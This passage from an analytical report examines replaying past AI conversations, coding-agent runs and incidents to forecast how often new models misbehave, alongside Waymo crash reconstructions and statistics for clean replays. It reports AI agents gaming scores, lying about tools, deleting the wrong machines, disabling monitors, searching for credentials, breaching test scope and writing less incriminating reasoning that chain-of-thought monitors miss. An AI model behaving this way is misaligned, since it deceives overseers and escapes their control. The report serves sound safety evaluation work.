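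A rebuilt environment has no fixed limit and stays valid as long as the candidate uses only the parts that the developer rebuilt correctly. Shen and colleagues reproduced about three quarters of their agent's runs from start to finish, and the runs averaged 61 steps. An environment that is accurate along the logging agent's path may be inaccurate elsewhere, so the developer should check a sample of the candidate's runs for files and services that the logging agent never used. If another model simulates missing tools, the developer should separately check its responses against those of the real tools.

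The software company plans to use its new model for whole tasks, so it can start most replays at the first step. It can restore the files as they were when the engineer made the request, then let both the candidate and the old agent work from there. Starting from a prefix of an old run is more useful for testing dangerous situations that the candidate would rarely reach by itself, such as finding a password that gives access to the production database.

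## Forecasts of misbehaviour checked after release

OpenAI has replayed ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often new models will misbehave, then checked the forecasts after release, much as bank supervisors check a risk limit. It calls this method deployment simulation. The study, by Williams and colleagues, tests replay as a safety forecast more directly than the experiments on bug fixes and driving do, because it compares predicted rates of misbehaviour with rates in real use.

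### From old conversations to a forecast

The method starts with the resampling described earlier and has five steps:

1. Draw prefixes at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Have the candidate write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grader's instructions for each kind, and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast.
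5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the versions that reason before answering. The sample left out business customers, programs that call the models directly, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and any conversation with an attached file, so the main results are about ordinary chat.

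The list had 20 categories. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and the other nine mostly covered dishonest or evasive conduct, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation. For the nine conduct categories, it also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the graders' mistakes. If a grader misses half of the lies in both the replay and real use, the forecast can match the measured rate even though the true rate is twice as high.

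### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues measure the error of a forecast $p$ against the measured rate $r$ as a ratio:

$$\text{error} = \max\left(\frac{p}{r}, \frac{r}{p}\right)$$

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, where 1 is a perfect forecast. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of either 15 or 6.7.

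These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
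| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is the method's best result. The rate tripled from one model to the next, and the replay predicted the increase almost exactly.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a model is scored during training. The forecast was 21 times too low, and Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

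For a safety test, the direction of the errors matters as well as their size. Nine of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low by a factor of more than 1.5, and none was too high by that much. A developer that treated the forecasts as unbiased would therefore have expected a safer model than the one it released.

Williams and colleagues also tested whether replay could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's benchmark of difficult prompts, which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Among behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. Replay's one error was for sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall of a third but the real rate rose by two thirds.

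These 13 cases cover only disallowed content, because the benchmark has no prompts for the other categories. For large changes across all the categories, replay was right 84% of the time. The cases come from three releases, and only four are from GPT-5.4, the one release for which the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the outcomes. But a forum post by Williams and colleagues attributes the 92% figure (12 of 13) to the GPT-5.4 study.

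The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation correctly predicted 92% of error trends, a figure that excludes small changes. With those included, predictions from replay were correct in 20 of 27 cases (74%), and predictions from the difficult prompts were correct in 16. For the 14 small changes alone, both methods did little better than guessing, with 8 correct predictions from replay and 9 from the difficult prompts.

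Part of replay's lead on large changes also comes from one category. No model produced any extremist content on the difficult prompts, so that benchmark predicted no change in all three releases, which the study counts as three errors. Excluding the extremism category, replay scores 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts score 7 of 10. Replay may well be better, but ten cases are too few to establish that.

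### The rule "same rate as the last model"

A developer can also forecast without replay by assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. On GPT-5.4, the median error of this method, calculated from the published rates, was about 1.5, as it was for replay. Its worst error was about 5, compared with 21 for replay.

A high correlation between forecast and measured rates doesn't prove that a forecast is good either. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across three releases. But fabricated facts are about 70 times as common as extremism, so any forecast that roughly separates common behaviours from rare ones will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the replay's forecast has a correlation of about 0.88 with the measured rates, and using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

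The team's formal test compared the two methods by log-likelihood, which penalises a forecast according to how surprising it makes the measured rate:

$$L = -\left[r \ln p + (1-r)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

Replay had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories but a slightly higher penalty on average. A test of whether replay was better gave a p-value of 0.66, which did not support the team's main hypothesis.

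This score gives far more weight to common behaviours than to rare ones. The forecast for fabricated facts was 2.5 times too low, and its penalty was about 40 times as large as that for extremism, where the forecast was 3.5 times too low. Excluding fabricated facts would have given replay the better average score, while excluding lying about tools would have put it further behind. The overall result therefore depends heavily on a few categories, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes the grader for fabricated facts as less precise.

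Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better where rates changed substantially, which is where forecasts matter most. It came closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 more stable ones. This defence is weaker than it looks, because it sorts the categories by what happened after release. A rule that predicts no change is bound to do badly on the categories that changed, and nobody knows in advance which those will be.

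Before release, a developer can sort the categories only by the replay's predictions. In eight categories, the GPT-5.4 forecast differed from GPT-5.2's measured rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of these. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the replay predicted a fall but the rate rose.

It is better to compare a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one, because an error that affects both equally cancels out. Williams and colleagues do this when they score whether forecasts got the direction of change right, and OpenAI now reports its forecasts this way. However, this method predicts only relative change, and a safety claim needs an absolute rate.

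### What changed after registration

The team registered its forecasts, categories and statistical tests publicly before checking them, and disclosed everything it changed later. This makes it possible to follow how the results moved. The counts in the table, from Williams and colleagues, show how often replay had the lower penalty:

| Forecasts | Against the last model's rate | Against the difficult prompts |
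|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, first registration | 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

After GPT-5.4 came out, the team made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the new forecasts could not have drawn on them. But they were completed after the release and count as a second trial. The original forecasts, which a developer would have had when deciding whether to release, did not significantly beat either alternative.

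Williams and colleagues say the first registration came before release. But their live sample ran from 12 to 26 March, which the plan defines as 7 to 21 days after release. This implies a release on 5 March, one day before the registration. Time zones may explain the discrepancy. It does not affect the test, since the first live conversation in the sample came six days after the registration.

After seeing the outcomes, the team found that it had made two mistakes. One was a programming error that made the difficult prompts look like a worse predictor than they were. The other was a typing error in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which the team had registered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Replay had a better average score than the old rates until this figure was corrected, after which the old rates scored better.

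Both corrections made the team's own method look worse, and the team deserves credit for reporting them. Williams and colleagues made the corrections after they knew the outcomes, so they say the final result against the difficult prompts is not confirmatory, even though its p-value is below 0.05.

The difficult prompts are also a fairly easy baseline to beat. OpenAI chose them because earlier models failed on them, so the failure rate on these prompts may have little to do with the rate in ordinary use. To turn the scores into forecasts, the team fitted a line for each category through only three earlier models. For help with non-violent crime, this method forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, while the measured rate was 11.4.

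The third registered hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate above about 0.003%. An audit of the real conversations found none. Counting this as confirmation assumes that the audit would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample. The evidence for that assumption is that the audit found calculator hacking when it was run retrospectively on a replay of GPT-5.1. But calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the study, so it was easy to find.

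### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the replay treats the model differently from the real service, or because users send the new model different messages. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on its own traffic as a control arm. Let $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ be the rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations, $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ the rate when it answers prefixes from its own, and $r(5.4)$ its real rate. Then

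$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first ratio on the right measures the effect of the changed prompts, since both runs use the same model and replay software. The second measures environment fidelity, since both runs use the same model and source of prompts. If the old prompts double a behaviour's apparent rate and the replay software halves it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is right by accident.

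Most of the largest errors came from poor replay fidelity. With a perfect replay environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the replay must have understated it at least eightfold even on GPT-5.4's own conversations. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live service, which they have since fixed.

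This is encouraging, because a developer can improve its software but can't control what users type. The developer can also measure fidelity before release by replaying the old model on its own traffic. For the GPT-5.6 release, OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 and found a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned conduct. Several of the errors for misaligned conduct were too large to be due to chance.

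The small effect of changed prompts is harder to generalise, because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products and people probably used them in similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not cover a release that gives the model substantially new abilities. The software company in the earlier examples faces that kind of change if its engineers start trusting the new agent with longer jobs.

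Rates also drift while a single model is in use. For the typical category, the weekly rate varied more during one model's deployment than the average rate changed between models. The reverse was true for the quarter of categories with the most variation. OpenAI's updates to the model's instructions may cause some of the drift. A forecast that is right in the second week may therefore be wrong in the eighth, and the check on GPT-5.4 covered only two weeks. Williams and colleagues had sampled prefixes from a long period, but their later analysis suggests that sampling from the most recent weeks would have been better.

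Improving the replay can also make earlier forecasts impossible to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) published forecasts in April and described the method as still experimental and sometimes significantly biased. By the GPT-5.6 release in June, OpenAI had changed the software so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates of misbehaviour. A developer could avoid this by keeping the old graders and running them on the new model's traffic alongside any improved ones.

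### Imitated tools for coding agents

Chat replies are a poor guide to how an agent will behave when it edits files and runs commands. Williams and colleagues therefore replayed about 120,000 Codex runs from OpenAI staff, using GPT-5.4's runs to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.5. The tool imitator described earlier replaced the live systems. GPT-5.5 produced only one new turn in each replay, but that turn could include many tool calls, so this kind of replay can show what a model does after its first action.

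To measure realism, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4 judge two continuations of the same run, one real and one replayed, and asked which was real. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would pick the replayed one half the time. It picked the replayed one 11.6% of the time with a basic imitator, and 49.5% of the time with the four aids described earlier, such as the original run and the matching code.

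A replay can give the wrong rate of harm even when a judge can't tell it from a real run. Suppose the candidate checks for a backup before deleting a database, and the imitator replies that a recent one exists when the real server would have reported none. Both answers look realistic, but the candidate may behave very differently after each. A judge comparing typical runs will rarely see such a case, yet the harm rate may depend on a handful of them.

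The 49.5% is also partly an in-sample result, because the imitator had adapted to this type of judge. Over eight rounds, the researchers used agents to improve the imitator's instructions and the judge's in turn. When OpenAI used the newer GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, it picked the replayed run 42% of the time. The candidate had changed too, so the change of judge may not explain the whole difference.

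Better evidence comes from comparing predicted rates of misbehaviour with real ones. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex traffic, its rates matched the real ones "just about, within error bars", in OpenAI's words. Replay also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more seriously harmful actions than GPT-5.5, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitor. OpenAI reports that live monitoring inside the company found increases of similar size. In one live case, a user authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it ran the cleanup on three others and may have destroyed unsaved work.

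OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Graders flagged 34 seriously harmful actions by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference too large to be due to chance. They flagged GPT-6 Astra more often for searching for credentials, even though its total was lower.

Fewer flags may not mean proportionally less misbehaviour, because the monitor relies on the chain of thought. The same document reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious actions but only 60% of Astra's, such actions would have fallen by about 30%, not 53%. The comparison with live traffic wouldn't reveal this error, because the same monitor would miss the same kinds of actions there.

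OpenAI had tested an earlier version of this monitor on 21 real runs that staff had labelled as serious, and it caught them 97.6% of the time over repeated attempts. It did worse on unfamiliar kinds of harm. When researchers removed a category's description from its instructions, it rated fewer than half of the serious cases in that category as serious, though it still rated nearly all of them at least medium.

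A replay of everyday engineering work would also rarely put a model in unusual situations, such as a cybersecurity challenge where earlier attempts have failed and internet access seems to be on by accident. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulations of such challenges. According to OpenAI, Astra went outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Its actions included trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, so these rates may not carry over to real systems.

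### Whether the model notices the test

One reason to use real conversations is that models often recognise artificial tests, and may behave better when they do. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each conversation and judged whether it was a test. One monitor looked for reasoning in which the model wrote that it was undergoing an alignment test. Another looked for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model. The figures are from Williams and colleagues:

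| Source | Judged to be a test | Model mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Replay looks far more like real use than the standard tests do. Those tests were easy to spot from format cues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". In most of the real conversations that the detector mistook for tests, users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

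The slightly lower rates of test awareness in the replay may point to a flaw. According to one reply to Williams and colleagues' forum post, models tend to suspect a test when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly. It suggests this is why awareness was lower in the replay without imitated tools than in real use. If so, the replay contained too few of these surprises, which matters because unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour, as Williams and colleagues note elsewhere.

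These figures come from GPT-5.2 answering prefixes from its own conversations, which is the easiest case. A new model has to continue from messages that another model wrote, and it may detect this. The detector judged the transcripts afterwards, so its score doesn't directly measure the model's reasoning when it answered.

Results from coding tasks have since been less reassuring. In OpenAI's replay of internal tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced that traffic, so part of the gap may reflect differences between models. OpenAI also reports almost identical rates of metagaming in replayed and real traffic.

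To check whether test awareness explained Astra's better behaviour, OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's output mentioned suspicion of a test. On the remaining tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than the other model. Its better behaviour was therefore not limited to runs where its output mentioned such suspicion, though unstated test awareness could still explain the difference.

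### Public conversations as a substitute

All of these forecasts come from one company, which supplied the models, the private conversations and the graders. Outsiders can't repeat the test without similar data, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats.

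The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat replay correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time. This is better than chance, but an outsider relying on it would still be wrong in more than a third of comparisons.

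In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one. The models in the original chats had never done this, so old conversations can reveal faults specific to a new model. However, the errors ranged widely, with 95% of predictions falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

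Sheahan and Carroll report prediction errors about 37 times larger in six categories that they associate with agentic work than in the other categories. The six include calculator hacking, lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. This figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight categories of misaligned conduct, since the six make up most of the eight. A few very large errors probably account for most of the 37-fold difference. It is still plausible that the predictions were worse for agentic work, because about two thirds of the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

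Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned conduct from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. This makes sense, since a grader can't easily tell that a model is hiding its doubts without seeing them.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Each model answered 10,000 prompts, and GPT-5.4 flagged replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented, high-stakes conversations. The two methods ranked those eleven almost identically (rank correlation 0.97).

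Sheahan and Carroll caution that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, so the result may not show that everyday chats reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Repeating the grading with another judge barely changed the order, but that judge was also an OpenAI model. ChatGPT traffic provided a check against real use in the earlier comparison, but neither ranking was checked against how often the other companies' models misbehave in real use.

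## Replaying past incidents and accidents

Developers also replay individual failures, usually to check that a fix works. The results are easy to misread because these replays start from runs that went wrong, rather than from a random sample of traffic as OpenAI's forecasts did.

### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model took actions that nobody had authorised, and some of its failures were of kinds that the company's existing tests had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met an obstacle, but this one often kept trying.

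OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to keep track of its instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

The small incident replay described earlier tested the monitor. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and that it judged all the misses low in severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

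The account doesn't give the number of environments, runs, catches or misses, so "considerably more" could mean a rise from 9 to 12 catches out of 20, or from 2 to 19. It also mentions no control arm in which the same model ran again under the old safeguards. The quiet weeks after access resumed are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about the monitor alone because access was limited and OpenAI had changed several things at once.

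The severity ratings are also hard to assess. One of the misses was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill, but it timed out. "Low" may be a fair rating of what happened, but the same command might work in another run, so a safety test should also rate what the action could have done.

The replay may also have been partly in-sample. OpenAI used what it learned from the failures to build the safeguards, but doesn't say whether it held any incidents back for the test. A developer with 20 incidents could show its engineers 12 and keep the other 8 for the replay, ideally 8 that differ in kind from the 12.

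### Why an agent seems to improve without a fix

OpenAI's warning that a replayed run may not repeat the original action matters a great deal for the arithmetic.

Suppose the software company has 20 incidents in which its agent deleted something without permission. If the unchanged agent repeats a given failure only 40% of the time, the company should expect 8 deletions when it replays all 20 without a fix. So if it adds a warning to the agent's instructions and then sees 8 deletions, the 60% drop is not evidence that the warning worked.

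Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The 20 original runs were chosen because they failed. The second runs are not selected by outcome, so failures that were due to bad luck mostly do not recur.

An incident can recur in fewer than 40% of replays. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs. If every run carried the same risk, rerunning the exercise nine times, once for each violation, would produce about two more. That would look like a fall of nearly 80%, even though the model was the same.

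The average repeat rate can also hide two very different kinds of incident. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the unchanged agent fails on task $i$. The task enters the incident set with probability $p_i$ and then fails again with probability $p_i$, so the share of incidents that repeat is about

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Suppose the agent fails 90% of the time on 10 unusual tasks and 0.1% of the time on 10,000 ordinary ones. On average, the log will contain 9 incidents from the unusual tasks and 10 from the ordinary ones. In a replay, about 8 of the 9 will happen again and almost certainly none of the 10, a repeat rate of 43%. A fix that works only on the unusual tasks would eliminate the failures in the replay, but more than half of the harm would continue in live use.

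The remedy is to run both the fixed agent and the unchanged agent many times on each incident, in the same rebuilt environments. If each agent runs once per incident and the fix halves the failure rate, the fixed agent would typically fail 4 times and the unchanged agent 8 times. Even if the fix had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about three times in ten. With ten runs per incident, the counts would be about 40 and 80, and chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large.

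Repeated runs also show which incidents the replay can test. If the unchanged agent repeats its failure at a rate of $p$, it will get through $n$ replays without failing with probability $(1-p)^n$. At a repeat rate of 40%, it will get through three replays 22% of the time without any fix, and six replays less than 5% of the time. At a rate of nine in 43, getting below 5% takes 13 replays. If the unchanged agent doesn't fail once in 50 attempts, the company should record the incident as "not reproduced", even if the new agent's replays are also clean.

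Starting the replay just before the harmful step usually raises the repeat rate and saves computing time, but it tests less of the new agent's own behaviour.

A monitor is easier to test because it can be run on the original transcripts, which are known to contain the harmful action. The company should run both the new monitor and the old one on them, because some incidents are in the set only because the old monitor happened to miss them, and it might catch a few on a second run. This comparison measures only detection, because the transcripts don't show what the agent would have done after being paused.

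### Fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published a replay of fatal accidents in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021). Its cars had driven 6.1 million miles on public roads in 2019 without a severe collision, but fatal crashes are very rare, so this was weak evidence that the cars would avoid them. The paper cites estimates that it would take over 10 billion miles to show statistically that a driverless car prevents deaths.

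Waymo researchers started with every fatal crash from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, an Arizona city inside Waymo's service area. They excluded crashes in conditions that Waymo's cars didn't handle and crashes they couldn't reconstruct, which left 72. From police records, they worked out how each vehicle had moved before the impact. They then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software and simulated what would have happened.

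The software sometimes took the place of the initiator, the driver whose unexpected move led to the crash, and sometimes that of the responder, the driver who had to react. This gave 91 simulations:

| Role of Waymo's software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Little or no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the car from behind. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) also reports that the software avoided the crash or made it less severe in all 20 simulations involving a pedestrian or cyclist.

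A crash depends on two vehicles reaching the same place at almost the same moment, so a car that drove slightly slower in a replay could avoid it by luck. Scanlon and colleagues therefore aligned the vehicles' paths so that the driving software faced a similar conflict. An agent's developer can similarly check that the tempting password or misleading error message is still there when the candidate agent reaches that point.

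The study ran each simulation once and didn't vary the reconstruction, although reconstructions based on police reports can be inaccurate. It also compared the software with the drivers who had crashed. Their failure rate was 100% because the study selected only crashes, and some of them would probably have avoided the same crash on another day. Scanlon and colleagues suggest also comparing the software with an attentive human driver.

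Waymo later compared its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is always watching the road, using 16 conflicts from the study. The software prevented 12 of the crashes and the model prevented 10. The original drivers had prevented none, so most of the software's apparent gain in these cases came from comparing it with drivers who had already failed. A difference of two cases is too small to show whether the software or the model is better. But the comparison leaves out conflicts that the software never entered because it drove carefully.

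### Failures that only the new driver would cause

In the initiator's role, the software avoided all 52 crashes through ordinary driving, such as keeping to the speed limit and stopping at red lights. That is an advantage over people who speed or drive drunk, but the choice of cases nearly guaranteed the result, because every crash in the set began with something a human did wrong. The software might sometimes misread a road sign that any human would understand, but the set contains no crash with that cause. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the crashes they studied may not represent those a widely deployed automated system would have, and they don't present their results as a full estimate of its effect on safety.

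The software company would have the same problem. Suppose its old agent caused 20 incidents last year and the candidate would avoid 18 of them. The replay would show a 90% improvement. But if the candidate would also cause 30 incidents of a new kind, perhaps because it can use a backup service that the old agent never touched, the yearly total would rise from 20 to 32.

Waymo's broader test set partly addresses this. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes more than 13,000 simulated scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo checked whether these covered its own system's difficulties by looking at road tests in which a human test driver had taken over and a simulation showed that a collision would otherwise have followed. Those events came from the system's own mistakes, or at least from situations it had got into. The paper also describes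 a software release in which a change that sounds cautious, slowing down where the previous release had passed, led to more simulated collisions.

Waymo's later studies compare its cars' actual crash rates with human rates, so they include crashes that only a computer would cause, which the reconstructions could not include. But the cars must already be on the road, and the rarest outcomes still take an enormous number of miles to measure. A limited release with close monitoring has the same role for an AI agent, and OpenAI discovered its long-running model's new failures during limited use.

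An incident set also contains only the failures that somebody noticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests that were meant to be isolated. Anthropic found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a group of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident among them later, while preparing material for outside reviewers. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

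The wider search makes it less likely that Anthropic missed a similar case. However, all four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, so a fix that passes a replay of all four could still depend on some feature of those exercises.

### When limited ability keeps the record clean

A record can also contain few serious incidents because the agents were not capable enough to cause them. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk was low as of July, but thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They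 called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

This is expert judgement rather than measurement. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though METR says the company redacted nothing and the conclusions didn't change.

If past agents caused little harm mainly because their harmful attempts failed, their record is a poor guide to the next model's safety. The rate of harm is roughly the chance that an agent attempts something harmful multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. If an agent makes such an attempt in one task in 1,000 and 1% of its attempts succeed, harm occurs once in 100,000 tasks, and a log of 20,000 tasks will probably contain no harm. If the next model makes attempts just as often but succeeds half the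 time, harm occurs once in 2,000 tasks, or 50 times as often.

The log of 20,000 tasks would, however, contain about 20 failed attempts, which are the useful warning. A company should add them to its incident set, including those that failed only because a command timed out or the agent gave up. In the replay, it should check whether the candidate makes the same attempts and whether they now succeed.

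Failed attempts help only with harms that the old agent could try to cause. An agent that doesn't understand how the company's backups work won't try to disable them, so its log contains no attempt. To test for harms like this, the company has to build situations that a more capable agent could exploit, instead of taking them from the record.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four grounds for thinking that severe, pervasive misalignment has not gone unnoticed, one of which is experience with the company's earlier models. The report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Experience with earlier models is reasonable evidence if the next model is similar, but it is weakest after a large jump in ability, when a developer most needs to know what has changed.

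It is also difficult to tell when a model has become too capable for such an argument to hold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a different danger, AI speeding up AI research. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A developer could therefore keep relying on a clean record after its models had become capable of harms that earlier ones could not have caused.

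## How large a safety claim a replay can support

A replay with no failures shows only that the agent's failures are probably rarer than some limit, which depends on how many independent cases the developer replayed.

### From a clean replay to a limit

If an agent fails in a share $p$ of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

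$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent handles n cases without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean cases, a developer can claim with 95% confidence that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 cases. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/n. One failure raises the 95% limit to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. A developer who fixes the cause of the one failure needs new cases to get back to 3/n, because the old ones are now in-sample.

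Very rare harms require impractically large replays. If a harm occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has about a 10% chance of containing it, and a developer needs about 30 million to see it with 95% probability. Williams and colleagues give a harm at this rate as an example of what their method would probably miss. RobotCorp, the fictional company from the first section, could allow only about one unacceptable harm in 100 million tasks. To support that rate by replay alone, it would need 300 million tasks without such a harm, which is 30,000 times as many as its agent would do in the three months.

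The true rate may well be far below 3/n, but the reasons for thinking so come from outside the replay, and the safety case should state them separately.

### Missed failures and related cases

The rule of three assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only a share $s$ of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from $3/n$ to $3/(sn)$, which is $3.75/n$ at 80% sensitivity. This correction is valid only if $s$ is the grader's sensitivity to the harm in question. A clean replay puts no limit on the rate of a harm that the grader never detects.

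Developers have to measure a grader's sensitivity on known failures, and they usually have few serious ones. Even if a grader catches 21 out of 21, the 95% lower confidence limit on its sensitivity is only about 87%. If it also wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000, it produces about 100 false alarms in a million replies. When the real harm occurs once in a million replies, people have to read the flagged ones to find out whether it happened.

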